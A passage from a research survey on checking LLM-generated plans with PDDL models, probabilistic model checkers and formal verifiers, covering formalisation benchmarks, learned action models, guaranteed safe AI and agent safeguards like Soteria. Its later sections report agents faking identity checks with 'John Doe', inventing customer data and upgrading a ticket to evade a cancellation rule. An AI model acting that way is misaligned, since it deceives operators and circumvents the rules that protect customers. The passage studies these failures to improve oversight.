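| GPT-4.1 alone, whole plans | 25 | 0 | 0 |

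All the methods had the same information about the robot's abilities, so most of the improvement over plain GPT-4.1 comes from the planner and the hand-written model. The language models on their own often sent an arm out of reach or both hands to the same point. *BiPOP*'s remaining failures came from mistakes in the problem file and from the planner running out of time. VAL doesn't check whether the arms would collide, so the software that plans their movements has to do that.

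*A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (Saccon, Tikna and colleagues, 2025) presents PLANTOR, a system that uses GPT-4o to describe the actions of several robots in the logic language Prolog. People correct the descriptions, and a search finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. PLANTOR then works out which actions depend on which others, and an optimiser assigns robots and start times so that the job finishes as early as possible.

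GPT-4o described the general actions entirely correctly in six of seven examples, but it described the individual robot movements correctly in only two. In one case, it assumed that every movement started from the same position. People could fix the errors, but the worst example needed 18 changes. With corrected descriptions, two real robot arms built an arch from three blocks.

### Do these systems handle uncertain durations?

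None of these systems checks whether a schedule still works when an action takes longer than expected:

| System | What the language model writes | Durations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | the whole timed problem | fixed, from the task description |
| *BiPOP* | the starting state and goal | one unit for every action |
| Saccon and colleagues | facts, actions and goals, with human corrections | a range for each action |

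PLANTOR comes closest, since its optimiser produces a simple temporal network with a minimum and maximum duration for each action. Saccon and colleagues chose these limits cautiously, but the optimiser selects durations within them as if the robots could decide how long a movement takes. A program could instead test the network for controllability, as described earlier. Saccon and colleagues leave handling uncertainty to future work.

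## Where do the model and its probabilities come from, and what if they are wrong?

Every check described so far compares a plan with a model, so a mistake in the model can make the result wrong. A model needs facts, preconditions and effects, and a probabilistic model also needs a probability for each uncertain outcome. People can write these by hand. Language models can now write the PDDL too, a task called formalisation, and other programs can estimate the probabilities from recorded runs.

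### Valid files that describe the wrong problem

Suppose someone asks for the front door to be unlocked in the locked-house example from the first section, and a language model writes the problem file. Here are four possible results:

| Problem file | Result |
|---|---|
| the goal is `(unlocked front` with a bracket missing | the file doesn't parse |
| the goal is right, but `(on-hook k1)` is missing from the initial state | the file parses, but there is no plan because there is no key to take |
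| the goal is `(held k1)` | the planner returns `(take k1)`, and the door stays locked |
| the goal is `(unlocked front)` and the initial state is complete | the plan unlocks the door |

A parser detects the missing bracket, and a planner reports failure if the key is missing, but neither detects the wrong goal. `(take k1)` is a valid plan for the file with the wrong goal, so VAL would accept it too.

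Comparing the file word for word with a correct one would be too strict. The goal `(and (unlocked front) (held k1))` is also correct, because nobody can unlock the door without holding the key and no action in this model puts the key down.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, developed a test for whether two problem files describe the same problem:

1. Turn each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. Edges connect each fact to its objects, and labels record the order of the objects and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal.
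2. Add to each goal any fact that is true in every goal state the agent can reach. In the house example, this adds `(held k1)` to the goal `(unlocked front)`.
3. Look for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other that makes the two graphs identical.

If a description doesn't specify which objects to use, as in "make a tower of three blocks", the test compares the initial states and the goals separately, so any choice of blocks counts. Zuo and colleagues prove that the test accepts two files exactly when they are equivalent, provided both use the same domain file. The second step needs efficient code for each domain, which they wrote for Blocksworld, Gripper (where a robot carries balls between rooms) and a simplified Floortile.

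Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a plan, but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% therefore had a plan but didn't match the request. The best result was 34.2% correct, from a version of Gemma 2 27B that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task.

The language models often added object types that the supplied domain didn't have, probably because they had seen other versions of the domain in training, so not all of these errors were misunderstandings of the request. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

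The wording of the description also matters. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2025) found that most large enough models can formalise descriptions effectively, but do worse as the descriptions sound more natural.

### Newer results on formalisation

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a language model has to write both the domain file and the problem file from a description that names the actions but gives no predicates, preconditions or effects. The language model can edit its files, check their syntax and run a planner, for up to 50 steps. It can also have the plan reviewed using a second prompt that contains the original description but not the PDDL. In a puzzle about rings on pegs, for example, the review can point out that a plan removes a ring from under another.

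The researchers then ran the final plan in a simulator that the system couldn't use while writing the files. The table shows the results for DeepSeek v4 Flash on 106 problems from four domains.

| Level | Result | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the files aren't valid PDDL | 0 |
| 1 | the files are valid, but the planner finds no plan | 2 |
| 2 | there is a plan, but it doesn't work in the simulator | 9 |
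| 3 | the plan works | 95 |

The system therefore solved 89.6% of the problems. Without the reviewer it solved 73 problems, and DeepSeek solved 79 by writing plans directly. Results varied widely with the language model. Gemma 4 31B solved 65 problems with the full system, and Llama 4 Scout solved none.

Laule and colleagues don't claim that the generated files are equivalent to the correct ones. A working plan shows that the PDDL model allows at least one good plan, but a checker also has to reject bad ones. Suppose a language model leaves `(fits ?k ?d)` out of the precondition of `unlock`. In a house with one key, the planner still finds the right plan. If someone adds a second key that doesn't fit, a checker that uses this PDDL model will accept a plan to unlock the door with that key.

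Training can also improve formalisation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained small models to write problem files for 13 known domains. At test time, the models could also use error reports from a validator and a planner to repair their files. Among the files by Llama 3.1 8B that parsed, training alone raised the share with a plan from 9.7% to 80.1%, and repairs raised it to 80.7%. The average overlap between the facts in the model's files and those in the correct files rose from 52.9% to 82.8%.

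Repairing a file until the planner succeeds can introduce errors. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the language model omits a connection between two places, then adds it in response to the planner's report. This repair is correct in their test, where every problem has a solution. But if a road is actually closed and there is no other route, the same procedure might add the road anyway, and the resulting plan would send a truck down it.

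Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains by hand for *ALPSBench*, so that language models couldn't have memorised them. The models received descriptions of the types and predicates and had to write the actions. To compare a generated domain with the original, the researchers produced up to 100 plans for each of two problems and tested whether each domain's plans were valid in the other. On the 16 easy and medium domains, the stronger models nearly always wrote files that parsed, but no model matched the original on more than 5 of them.

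GPT-5-mini achieved that best result when it received only the actions' names and parameters. These leave details unspecified, so some mismatches may be reasonable alternatives. Stronger language models than those tested are now available.

On the eight hard domains, the most common mismatch was that the generated domain was too permissive, often because it lacked preconditions. The language models were also worse at noticing missing conditions or effects in an action than unnecessary ones. Without examples in the prompt, they correctly answered 70.5% of yes/no questions about missing conditions or effects, compared with 83.0% for added ones.

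Missing preconditions are especially harmful in a checker because they let impossible plans pass. Users of a generated model can look for them by testing plans that should fail, such as one that opens a door with the wrong key. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, recommend generating several candidate domains. A person could then concentrate on where the candidates differ.

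### How small errors add up

Even if the preconditions and effects are right, the probabilities may be slightly wrong. Suppose a plan has twenty independent steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If each step succeeds with probability 0.97, the plan's success probability is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

A short test may not distinguish an action that works with probability 0.97 from one that works with probability 0.99. The less reliable action has about a 19% chance of failing at most once in 100 attempts, and anyone who saw that result would probably estimate its reliability at 0.99 or higher.

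Plans that can recover from failures depend less on the exact probabilities. In the tyre example, let p be the probability of a puncture on each trip. The short road gets the driver home with probability (1 − p)², which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.16 for p = 0.6. The policy of taking the long road and changing every flat tyre succeeds with probability 1 whatever p is. Before spending time on a better estimate, a modeller can vary the probability and see whether the verdict changes.

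### Learning PPDDL from recorded runs

*Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) describes SAM+, which learns a PPDDL model from recorded runs and gives an interval for each probability instead of a single number. The records contain each action and the states before and after it.

SAM+ first assumes that an action's preconditions include everything that was true every time someone took it. For example, if all the recorded trips were in dry weather, dry weather becomes a precondition of driving. This may be stricter than necessary, but any action the learned model allows is also possible in reality.

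SAM+ learns an action's effects one fact at a time. Let n be the number of times the agent took the action while the fact was false, and k the number of those times the fact became true. The user chooses δ, the acceptable probability that an interval misses the true value.

| What the records show | Interval for the probability |
|---|---|
| the fact never became true | from 0 to ln(1/δ)/n |
| it sometimes became true | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) |
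| it became true every time | from 1 − ln(1/δ)/n to 1 |

With δ = 0.05, if a car has 50 punctures in 100 trips, the interval for its puncture probability is 0.364 to 0.636. After 5,000 punctures in 10,000 trips, the interval is 0.486 to 0.514.

An action that worked in all 100 recorded attempts has a success probability interval of 0.97 to 1. A plan that uses it twenty times therefore has a guaranteed success probability of only 0.54. Raising that guarantee to 0.95 would take about 1,170 attempts without a failure.

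Each of these intervals covers one fact and one action. For all of them to be right at once, SAM+ has to divide δ by twice the number of facts times the number of ground actions, and use the result for each one. The tyre example with 20 stops has 41 changing facts and 420 ground actions, so after 100 successful attempts, the lower limit for an action is only 0.87. Juba and Stern expect that the method can be extended to action schemas, which would let it combine data from different stops.

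SAM+ also assumes that facts change independently. In the earlier example, where cargo falls out only after a puncture, SAM+ would learn how likely each mishap is but not the link between them, even with unlimited data. Juba and Stern suggest treating each small group of linked facts as a single variable. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, continue the work on learning such models automatically.

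### Checking against the worst case

A model with intervals represents a whole set of MDPs, one for each way of choosing probabilities within the limits. Such a model is called an interval MDP. A checker can calculate the lowest success probability that any of these MDPs gives for a policy π:

v(s) = min Σₛ′ P(s, π(s), s′) v(s′)

The checker takes the minimum over all the probability distributions that the intervals allow. To find it, the checker first gives every possible next state its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the states with the lowest values, up to each state's highest allowed probability.

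If the probability of a puncture is between 0.364 and 0.636, the short road succeeds with probability between 0.364² ≈ 0.13 and 0.636² ≈ 0.40. The plan therefore passes if the required probability of success is 0.1 and fails if it is 0.5. If it is 0.3, there are too few data to tell, and the user needs more data or a different plan.

A planner can also search for the policy with the best worst case. Juba and Stern prove that such a policy does nearly as well as the people or programs in the recorded runs, if there are enough of these. Let p be the success probability in the recorded runs, L their average length, |A| the number of actions and |F| the number of facts. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learned model leads to policies that solve similar problems with probability at least p − ε, if the number of runs is at least

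4096 |A|² |F|³ L² ln(4|F||A|/δ) / ((1 − ε)⁴ ε⁴)

For 5 actions, 10 facts, 10 steps per run, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives more than a quadrillion runs. That many runs is always sufficient, but far fewer may be enough in practice. The number grows polynomially with the number of facts, even though the number of states grows exponentially.

An ordinary PPDDL planner needs a single number for each probability, so Juba and Stern also explain how to use the middle of each interval. The resulting file includes preconditions that forbid an action wherever its intervals are still too wide. For plans up to a chosen length, the planner can then overestimate the success probability by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

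Worst-case planning favours familiar options. Suppose one route worked on 900 of 1,000 trips and another on 19 of 20. With δ = 0.05, the intervals are 0.86 to 0.94 for the familiar route and 0.65 to 1 for the new one. A worst-case planner takes the familiar route, although the new one has the better record so far. If it never tries the new route again, that interval never narrows. In the extreme case, every interval runs from 0 to 1, and the model is certain to include the true probabilities but is useless for choosing a plan.

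The calculation can also be more pessimistic than the data justify, because it can use a different probability in each state. Suppose a plan succeeds if a coin lands heads and then tails, and the coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If that probability is the same on both tosses, the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An interval MDP allows heads to have probability 0.4 on the first toss and 0.6 on the second. Tails then has probability 0.4 on the second toss, so the plan's probability of success falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

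### Learning by experiment

Recorded runs can't show what happens in situations that nobody tried. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a program that runs its own experiments on an agent. The program needs the names of the instructions the agent accepts and a set of predicates it can test in any state, but it doesn't need to know how the agent works inside.

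The result is a description close to PPDDL. Here is one for a robot waiter, with some names changed:

```
(:capability pick-item
  :parameters   (?thing ?place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?place) (at ?place ?thing)
                     (has-charge) (empty-arm))
  :effect       (probabilistic
                  0.7 (and (holding ?thing)
                           (not (at ?place ?thing))
                           (not (empty-arm)))
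                  0.2 (not (has-charge))
                  0.1 (and)))
```

The robot picks up the item with probability 0.7 and runs out of charge with probability 0.2. Otherwise, nothing changes.

The program has three options for each predicate in each precondition or effect: the predicate is true, it is false, or it doesn't appear. It takes two options at a time and uses a nondeterministic planner to design an experiment in which they would produce different results. To find out whether `pick-item` needs `(has-charge)`, for instance, it could run the battery down and then ask the robot to pick something up. The agent's behaviour rules out at least one option.

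The robot has three instructions, and its model uses five predicates. For each instruction, the program chooses how each predicate appears in the precondition and in the effect, which makes 30 choices. Each choice has three options, so testing every combination would mean comparing 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, models.

Finally, the program estimates the probabilities from how often each outcome occurred. It doesn't give intervals for these estimates, so a user would have to work out separately how much to trust them. If the experiments take place in a simulator, the estimates describe the simulator and may not hold for the real robot.

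### Random outcomes and unknown outcomes

A probability of 0.5 can describe a worn key that turns the lock on half of all attempts, or an untested key that is equally likely to work every time or never. The table shows the success probability of three plans.

| Plan | Worn key | Untested key |
|---|---|---|
| try the key once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| try it up to three times | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| open three identical locks, with one attempt at each | 0.125 | 0.5 |

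A checker that treats the untested key as a worn one overestimates the value of trying again and underestimates the chance of succeeding several times in a row. Narrowing the interval around the success probability doesn't correct this. If 100 people each try a different key once and 50 succeed, the records fit both the explanation that every key works about half the time and the explanation that about half the keys always work and the rest never do. Ten attempts with each of ten keys would distinguish the two.

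In PPDDL, `(probabilistic 0.5 (unlocked ?d))` in the effect of `unlock` describes the worn key. For the untested key, the random choice belongs in the initial state:

```
(:init (probabilistic 0.5 (works k1)) ...)
```

The effect of `unlock` then becomes `(when (works ?k) (unlocked ?d))`. This gives the right answer for a fixed list of actions. But as with the bomb in the package, an agent in an MDP would know whether the key works before trying it.

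*Planning with Uncertain Action Models* (Percassi, Saetti and Scala, 2026) studies actions whose effect is unknown until an agent first uses them and stays the same from then on. One example is a train that may not be running because of a strike, in which case trying again won't help. A solution is a strategy that reaches the goal whatever effects the actions turn out to have. For example, a traveller could try the train first and take the bus if there is a strike, as long as the bus is still available.

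In the nondeterministic planning problems described earlier, an action can have a different outcome each time it is taken. Percassi and his co-authors considered testing on existing problems of this kind, but found that none had a solution under the new rule, because they all required repeating an action until it worked.

They translate the new kind of problem into two older ones. The translation into nondeterministic planning replaces each uncertain action with a deterministic one after its first use. The translation into classical planning deals with the outcomes one after another:

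1. When the plan first uses an uncertain action, it continues with one of the outcomes and stores the state that each of the others would produce.
2. When it reaches the goal, it goes back to the most recently stored state and continues from there.
3. The plan is complete when it has reached the goal from every stored state.

If eight actions have two possible effects each, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models, but the plan never requires storing more than eight states at once. Percassi and colleagues use this limit to prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.

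Neither translation was better in every domain. Choosing the faster translation for each problem would have solved about 20% more problems than using only the classical one and about 6% more than using only the nondeterministic one.

This approach doesn't need probabilities, but the modeller has to list every possible effect of each action. It also finds no solution if both the train and the bus may be cancelled.

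### Treating a language model's guesses as hypotheses

A language model can supply a probability as easily as a precondition, but the probability is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge that foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) don't yet provide reliably calibrated probabilities for the knowledge they generate. They give this as a reason for their design but didn't measure calibration.

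Their household robot therefore treats each of the language model's guesses as true, false or unknown, instead of requiring probabilities, and tests the unknown ones. Suppose someone asks for a heated chicken burger. The model might guess that there is a burger in the fridge and that it contains chicken. For each guess, the model also writes a condition for testing it, such as the robot standing in front of the open fridge.

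The planner then makes a plan that includes the tests and assumes they will confirm the guesses. Using an untested guess carries a large penalty in the model, so the planner normally schedules the test first. If a test refutes a guess, the language model makes a new one and the planner replans.

This also works for the effects of actions. In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds without knowing what its buttons did. It guessed that one button added 10 seconds, but when it pressed that button, the time increased by only 5. It corrected the effect in its model and then set the right time.

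Xiao and colleagues compared this method with two other planners, one that treats the guesses as facts and one that has no guesses. GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Use of the guesses | Simulated blocks | Simulated homes | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| as facts | 42 | 65 | 27 |
| as hypotheses to test | 87 | 82 | 93 |

Each method had only 15 runs in the real home, but the difference between 4 and 14 successes is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers repeated failed movements and corrected some mishaps by hand, so the results measure planning, not the robot's physical skill.

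The planner ignores the possibility that a guess is wrong until a test refutes it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the robot too optimistic when a decision involves risk. Pressing an unknown button on a microwave does little harm if the guess is wrong, but if the wrong button could start a fire, the robot would need at least a rough probability before it pressed anything.

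## Does a passed check make an AI agent safe?

A plan can reach its goal in a model and still hurt someone in reality. A checker notices the harm only if the model includes it and a rule forbids it. Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI systems on checks of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

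- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The result can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

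Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that testing alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles, but that rate may change if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

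### A knife, a drawer and a child

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give an example that is small enough to show all three components. Someone asks a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot can leave the knife on the table or put it in a drawer. With invented probabilities, the world model could contain these PPDDL actions:

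```
(:action leave-on-table
  :parameters   ()
  :precondition (holding-knife)
  :effect       (and (not (holding-knife)) (knife-down)
                     (when (child-near)
                           (probabilistic 0.05 (injury)))))

(:action store-in-drawer
  :parameters   ()
  :precondition (and (holding-knife) (drawer-open))
  :effect       (and (not (holding-knife)) (knife-down)
                     (when (child-near)
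                           (probabilistic 0.002 (injury)))))
```

The safety specification could be a PCTL formula, with a second formula for the task itself:

```
P<=0.01 [ F "injury" ]
P>=0.95 [ F "down" ]
```

Without the second formula, a robot that held the knife forever would pass.

A model checker can act as the verifier. It calculates an injury probability of 0.05 for the table, which fails, and 0.002 for the drawer, which passes. To let others confirm the result, it can also output a certificate that gives every state s a number V(s) of at least 0. The number must be 1 in every state with an injury, and in all other states it must satisfy

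V(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

V therefore never rises on average, so the probability of an injury can't be higher than V in the starting state. For the drawer, V can be 0.002 until the robot lets go of the knife, 1 after an injury and 0 otherwise. Only one step involves chance, and the expected value of V after it is 0.002 × 1 + 0.998 × 0 = 0.002, the same as before. Anyone can check these conditions one state at a time without trusting the program that found the numbers. Functions of this kind are called supermartingales.

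People have to choose the 1% limit. Dalrymple and his co-authors want such limits to come from collective deliberation if possible, and suggest stating them as the number of harmful events per year. The unit matters because small risks add up when an action is repeated. If the robot puts a knife in the drawer near a child once a day, with a 0.002 probability of injury each time, the chance of at least one injury in a year is 52%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the probability each time would have to be less than about 1 in 36,000.

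### SafePlanBench and what came of it

SafePlanBench was a project to test PDDL planning as a small instance of this approach. Agustín Martinez Suñé ran it with Tan Zhi Xuan, a co-author of the 2024 proposal. A language model would translate instructions into PDDL, and a planner would enforce the safety rules. According to the project's page on the funding site Manifund, preliminary experiments suggested that this design kept the agent safe even under severe input changes and deliberate attacks.

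The benchmark was meant to test that finding on many more problems. Martinez Suñé built a generator for tasks in which a robot carries objects between rooms, with adjustable numbers of objects, rooms and safety rules. He also hoped to use how hard a rule is for a planner to predict whether language models would break it. But the project's updates include no results from a large-scale evaluation. He later closed the project and moved the work into another one funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

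The main published result so far is in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which proves that, with suitably designed rewards, the value function of a policy that satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 contains a valid certificate. A value function gives the expected reward from each state. Reinforcement learning programs already estimate value functions, so they could supply candidate certificates for a separate program to check. An inaccurate estimate may fail the check even if the policy is correct. Martinez Suñé is now extending this work to agents based on language models.

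ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first, has also changed direction. The agency dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver many of the same capabilities soon (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. The programme is building tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates, and its first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

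### Too many states

The real world has far too many states to check. A program can ask a language model what it would do in each of the 17 states of a frozen lake, as in Gross and colleagues' experiment, but it can't do this for every state of a city.

A checker can group similar states instead. The child's distance from the drawer can be any number, so an exact model has infinitely many states, but two groups, "at the drawer" and "elsewhere", might be enough. Each group gets a range of probabilities that covers all of its states, which turns the model into an interval MDP. If the ranges are right, the exact model can't do worse than the worst case for the groups.

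Suppose the true probability of an injury is 0.03 when the child is at the drawer and at most 0.002 elsewhere. With a single group for the whole room, the checker has to assume 0.03, so it always rejects the drawer plan. With two groups, it accepts the plan whenever the child is elsewhere. Groups that are too large make the checker reject safe plans, not accept dangerous ones. If developers never deploy a system that fails the check, this error leaves them with a useless system rather than causing an accident.

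This answers the objection in principle, but current model checkers are unlikely to scale to such problems unless capable AI helps find certificates. The hardest part may be building a world model that combines physics, machines and people, and justifying the ranges in it.

### Harms that the model leaves out

Deleting the two `when` effects from the knife example leaves an ordinary PDDL model in which both plans are valid. A planner would choose the table, because using the drawer means opening it first.

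DESPITE, a benchmark by Zhang, Qu and co-authors, has 12,279 tasks with this structure. Each task has a basic version without the danger and a second with it. The language model receives the basic version and a description of the situation, and a validator checks the model's plan against both versions.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to write a valid plan for only 0.4% of 1,044 of the harder tasks, but wrote a dangerous one for more than 28%. GPT-5 was the safest of the 23 models, yet nearly one in five of its valid plans was dangerous. A validator with only the basic version would have accepted all of these dangerous plans.

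Better planning didn't bring a similar improvement in safety. Among 18 open models, the share of tasks with a valid plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

DESPITE can detect these dangers because its creators wrote them into the second version. A robot's owner would have to do the same, including for harms other than physical injury. In one task, for example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service. Guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate effects where feasible. But the specification determines which effects are relevant, so if it has no rule about interrupting people, a model that omits the church service still meets the requirement.

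Some harms are also hard to define. For example, deciding whether an argument manipulates people takes judgement, and nobody has a predicate for it. People could make such judgements when they write the specification, so that the AI system only has to prove that its plan complies, but they would still have to find a definition.

### Actions that don't do what their names suggest

A planning model can include the right predicate and still be wrong about which actions make it true. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, entered "John Doe" and "12345" into the function that finds a customer by name and ZIP code. The function accepted them, the agent got into an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

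Suppose a PDDL model of this agent has an action `verify-identity` with the effect `(verified ?customer)`, and changing an address requires that fact. The agent's calls would follow the model exactly, even though the agent never verified anyone's identity.

A stricter model could require the name and ZIP code to come from the customer or an earlier function call. Sah and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but didn't test them. Such a check would prevent this mistake, but only if the modeller thought to include it.

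### A review of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues assessed the evidence for methods that specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. They searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies after one person screened 71 records. As a test, three of the authors later screened the results of a repeated search and mostly agreed with one another. However, the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three would have included 11 others that the review lacks. The review therefore covers only part of the field.

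They rated nine main findings with GRADE, a system for grading how certain a body of evidence is. Two received the second-highest rating, Moderate, and seven received the lowest, Very Low, which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Here are five of the nine:

| Finding | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 1 benchmark, 16 agents | Moderate |
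| Over 90% of the LTL formulas that language models write have correct syntax | at least 4 studies | Moderate |
| Rules enforced during execution can give full compliance in closed domains | 2 studies | Very Low |
| Probabilistic monitoring can warn of a violation in advance | 1 study (*ProbGuard*) | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely | 1 study (*The Verifier Tax*) | Very Low |

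These ratings may be too high. Dantas and his co-authors started each rating at High and lowered it for weaknesses such as a narrow domain or a single study, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

### The verifier tax

The last finding in the table suggests that blocking unsafe actions doesn't lead to safe results. Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. In one version, the agent acted freely. In another, it planned first, and a verifier could reject each action before it took effect. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, which included the company's rules.

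For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier blocked 94% of the actions that broke the rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage completed without breaking a rule.

| Agent and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
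| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

With a third version, whose verifier didn't have the company's rules in its prompt, GLM-4-9B completed 5.3% of the airline tasks safely. In the other 11 combinations of agent, domain and version, the agents completed fewer than 5% safely.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents blocked by the verifier look for other unsafe routes. But the agents completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier, and the share was the same or slightly higher with one. The agent that entered "John Doe" had no verifier to evade. The results show that this verifier did little good, but they don't show that it made the agents less safe. The versions with planning and verification also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

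The 94% may also be misleading, because it probably leaves out made-up data that the verifier didn't recognise. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up data, such as invented customer details, in 93.7% of its shop tasks, and a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling where an identifier came from.

Agents also rarely recovered after the verifier or the software rejected an action, completing between 6% and 26% of those tasks, depending on the setting. In one successful case, an agent tried to change a flight before checking the passenger's identity. The verifier reported the missing step, and the agent asked for either a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, then completed the task safely.

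### Verifying the whole plan first

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that gives the agent a checked plan to return to after a block. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the company's policy into formal rules, and people correct them.
2. For each request, the language model writes a plan with branches for the possible results of each function call.
3. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the language model repairs the plan, up to eight times.
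4. During execution, a monitor tests each call against the rules and blocks any violation. The agent can then see which steps of the plan remain.

For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger hasn't already taken one of the flights. If r is the reservation, the rule is

cancel(r) at step i ⇒ no-flown(r) returned "true" at some step j < i

Suppose the language model's plan looks up the reservation, confirms that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and cancels it. Dafny finds a path that cancels the reservation without calling `no-flown`, so it rejects the plan before the agent does anything to the reservation.

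He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 involving files, documents and a command line. Soteria never broke a rule with any of the four language models. The table compares the percentage of tasks it completed without a violation with the percentage for the best of four alternatives, one of which was to use no safeguards.

| Language model | Airline | Shop | Files and documents |
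|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Opus gained the most in the shop, partly because the plan specifies when the agent should act. Without safeguards, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human.

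When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts at repair, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the rule-based monitor AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus completed 30.2% of the file tasks without safeguards, counting those completed with violations, and 18.6% with Soteria. In the airline and shop tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an agent without safeguards.

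### What Soteria's guarantee depends on

The monitor, not plan verification, produces the perfect compliance. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed all the rules in 74% of tasks with an unverified plan and in 80% with a verified one. It reached 100% only when the monitor was added. The plan still helps because it can include steps that a rule requires later, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that looks only at the current call can't ensure that those steps happen.

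The monitor enforces the same 98 rules that the researchers used to count violations, so a score of 100% shows that it works as designed, but the rules could still be incomplete. People checked them against the policies by hand, and corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results. A new company's rules wouldn't have been corrected this way.

An agent might obey the rules and still defeat their purpose. In one unguarded run, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify, so the agent upgraded it to business class, which may be cancelled, and then cancelled it. The researchers count the upgrade as a workaround the policy doesn't permit. But their formal cancellation rule requires only that an earlier lookup show a business-class ticket. An agent that upgraded the ticket and looked it up again before cancelling would appear to satisfy that rule.

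Soteria's proofs also assume that each function behaves as its formal description specifies. If the monitor detects a result that contradicts the description, it stops the agent, but only after the call has happened. The descriptions cover only the company's software, and the proofs contain no probabilities. Soteria is therefore a much narrower system than the one Dalrymple and his co-authors propose.

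### Do the two results conflict?

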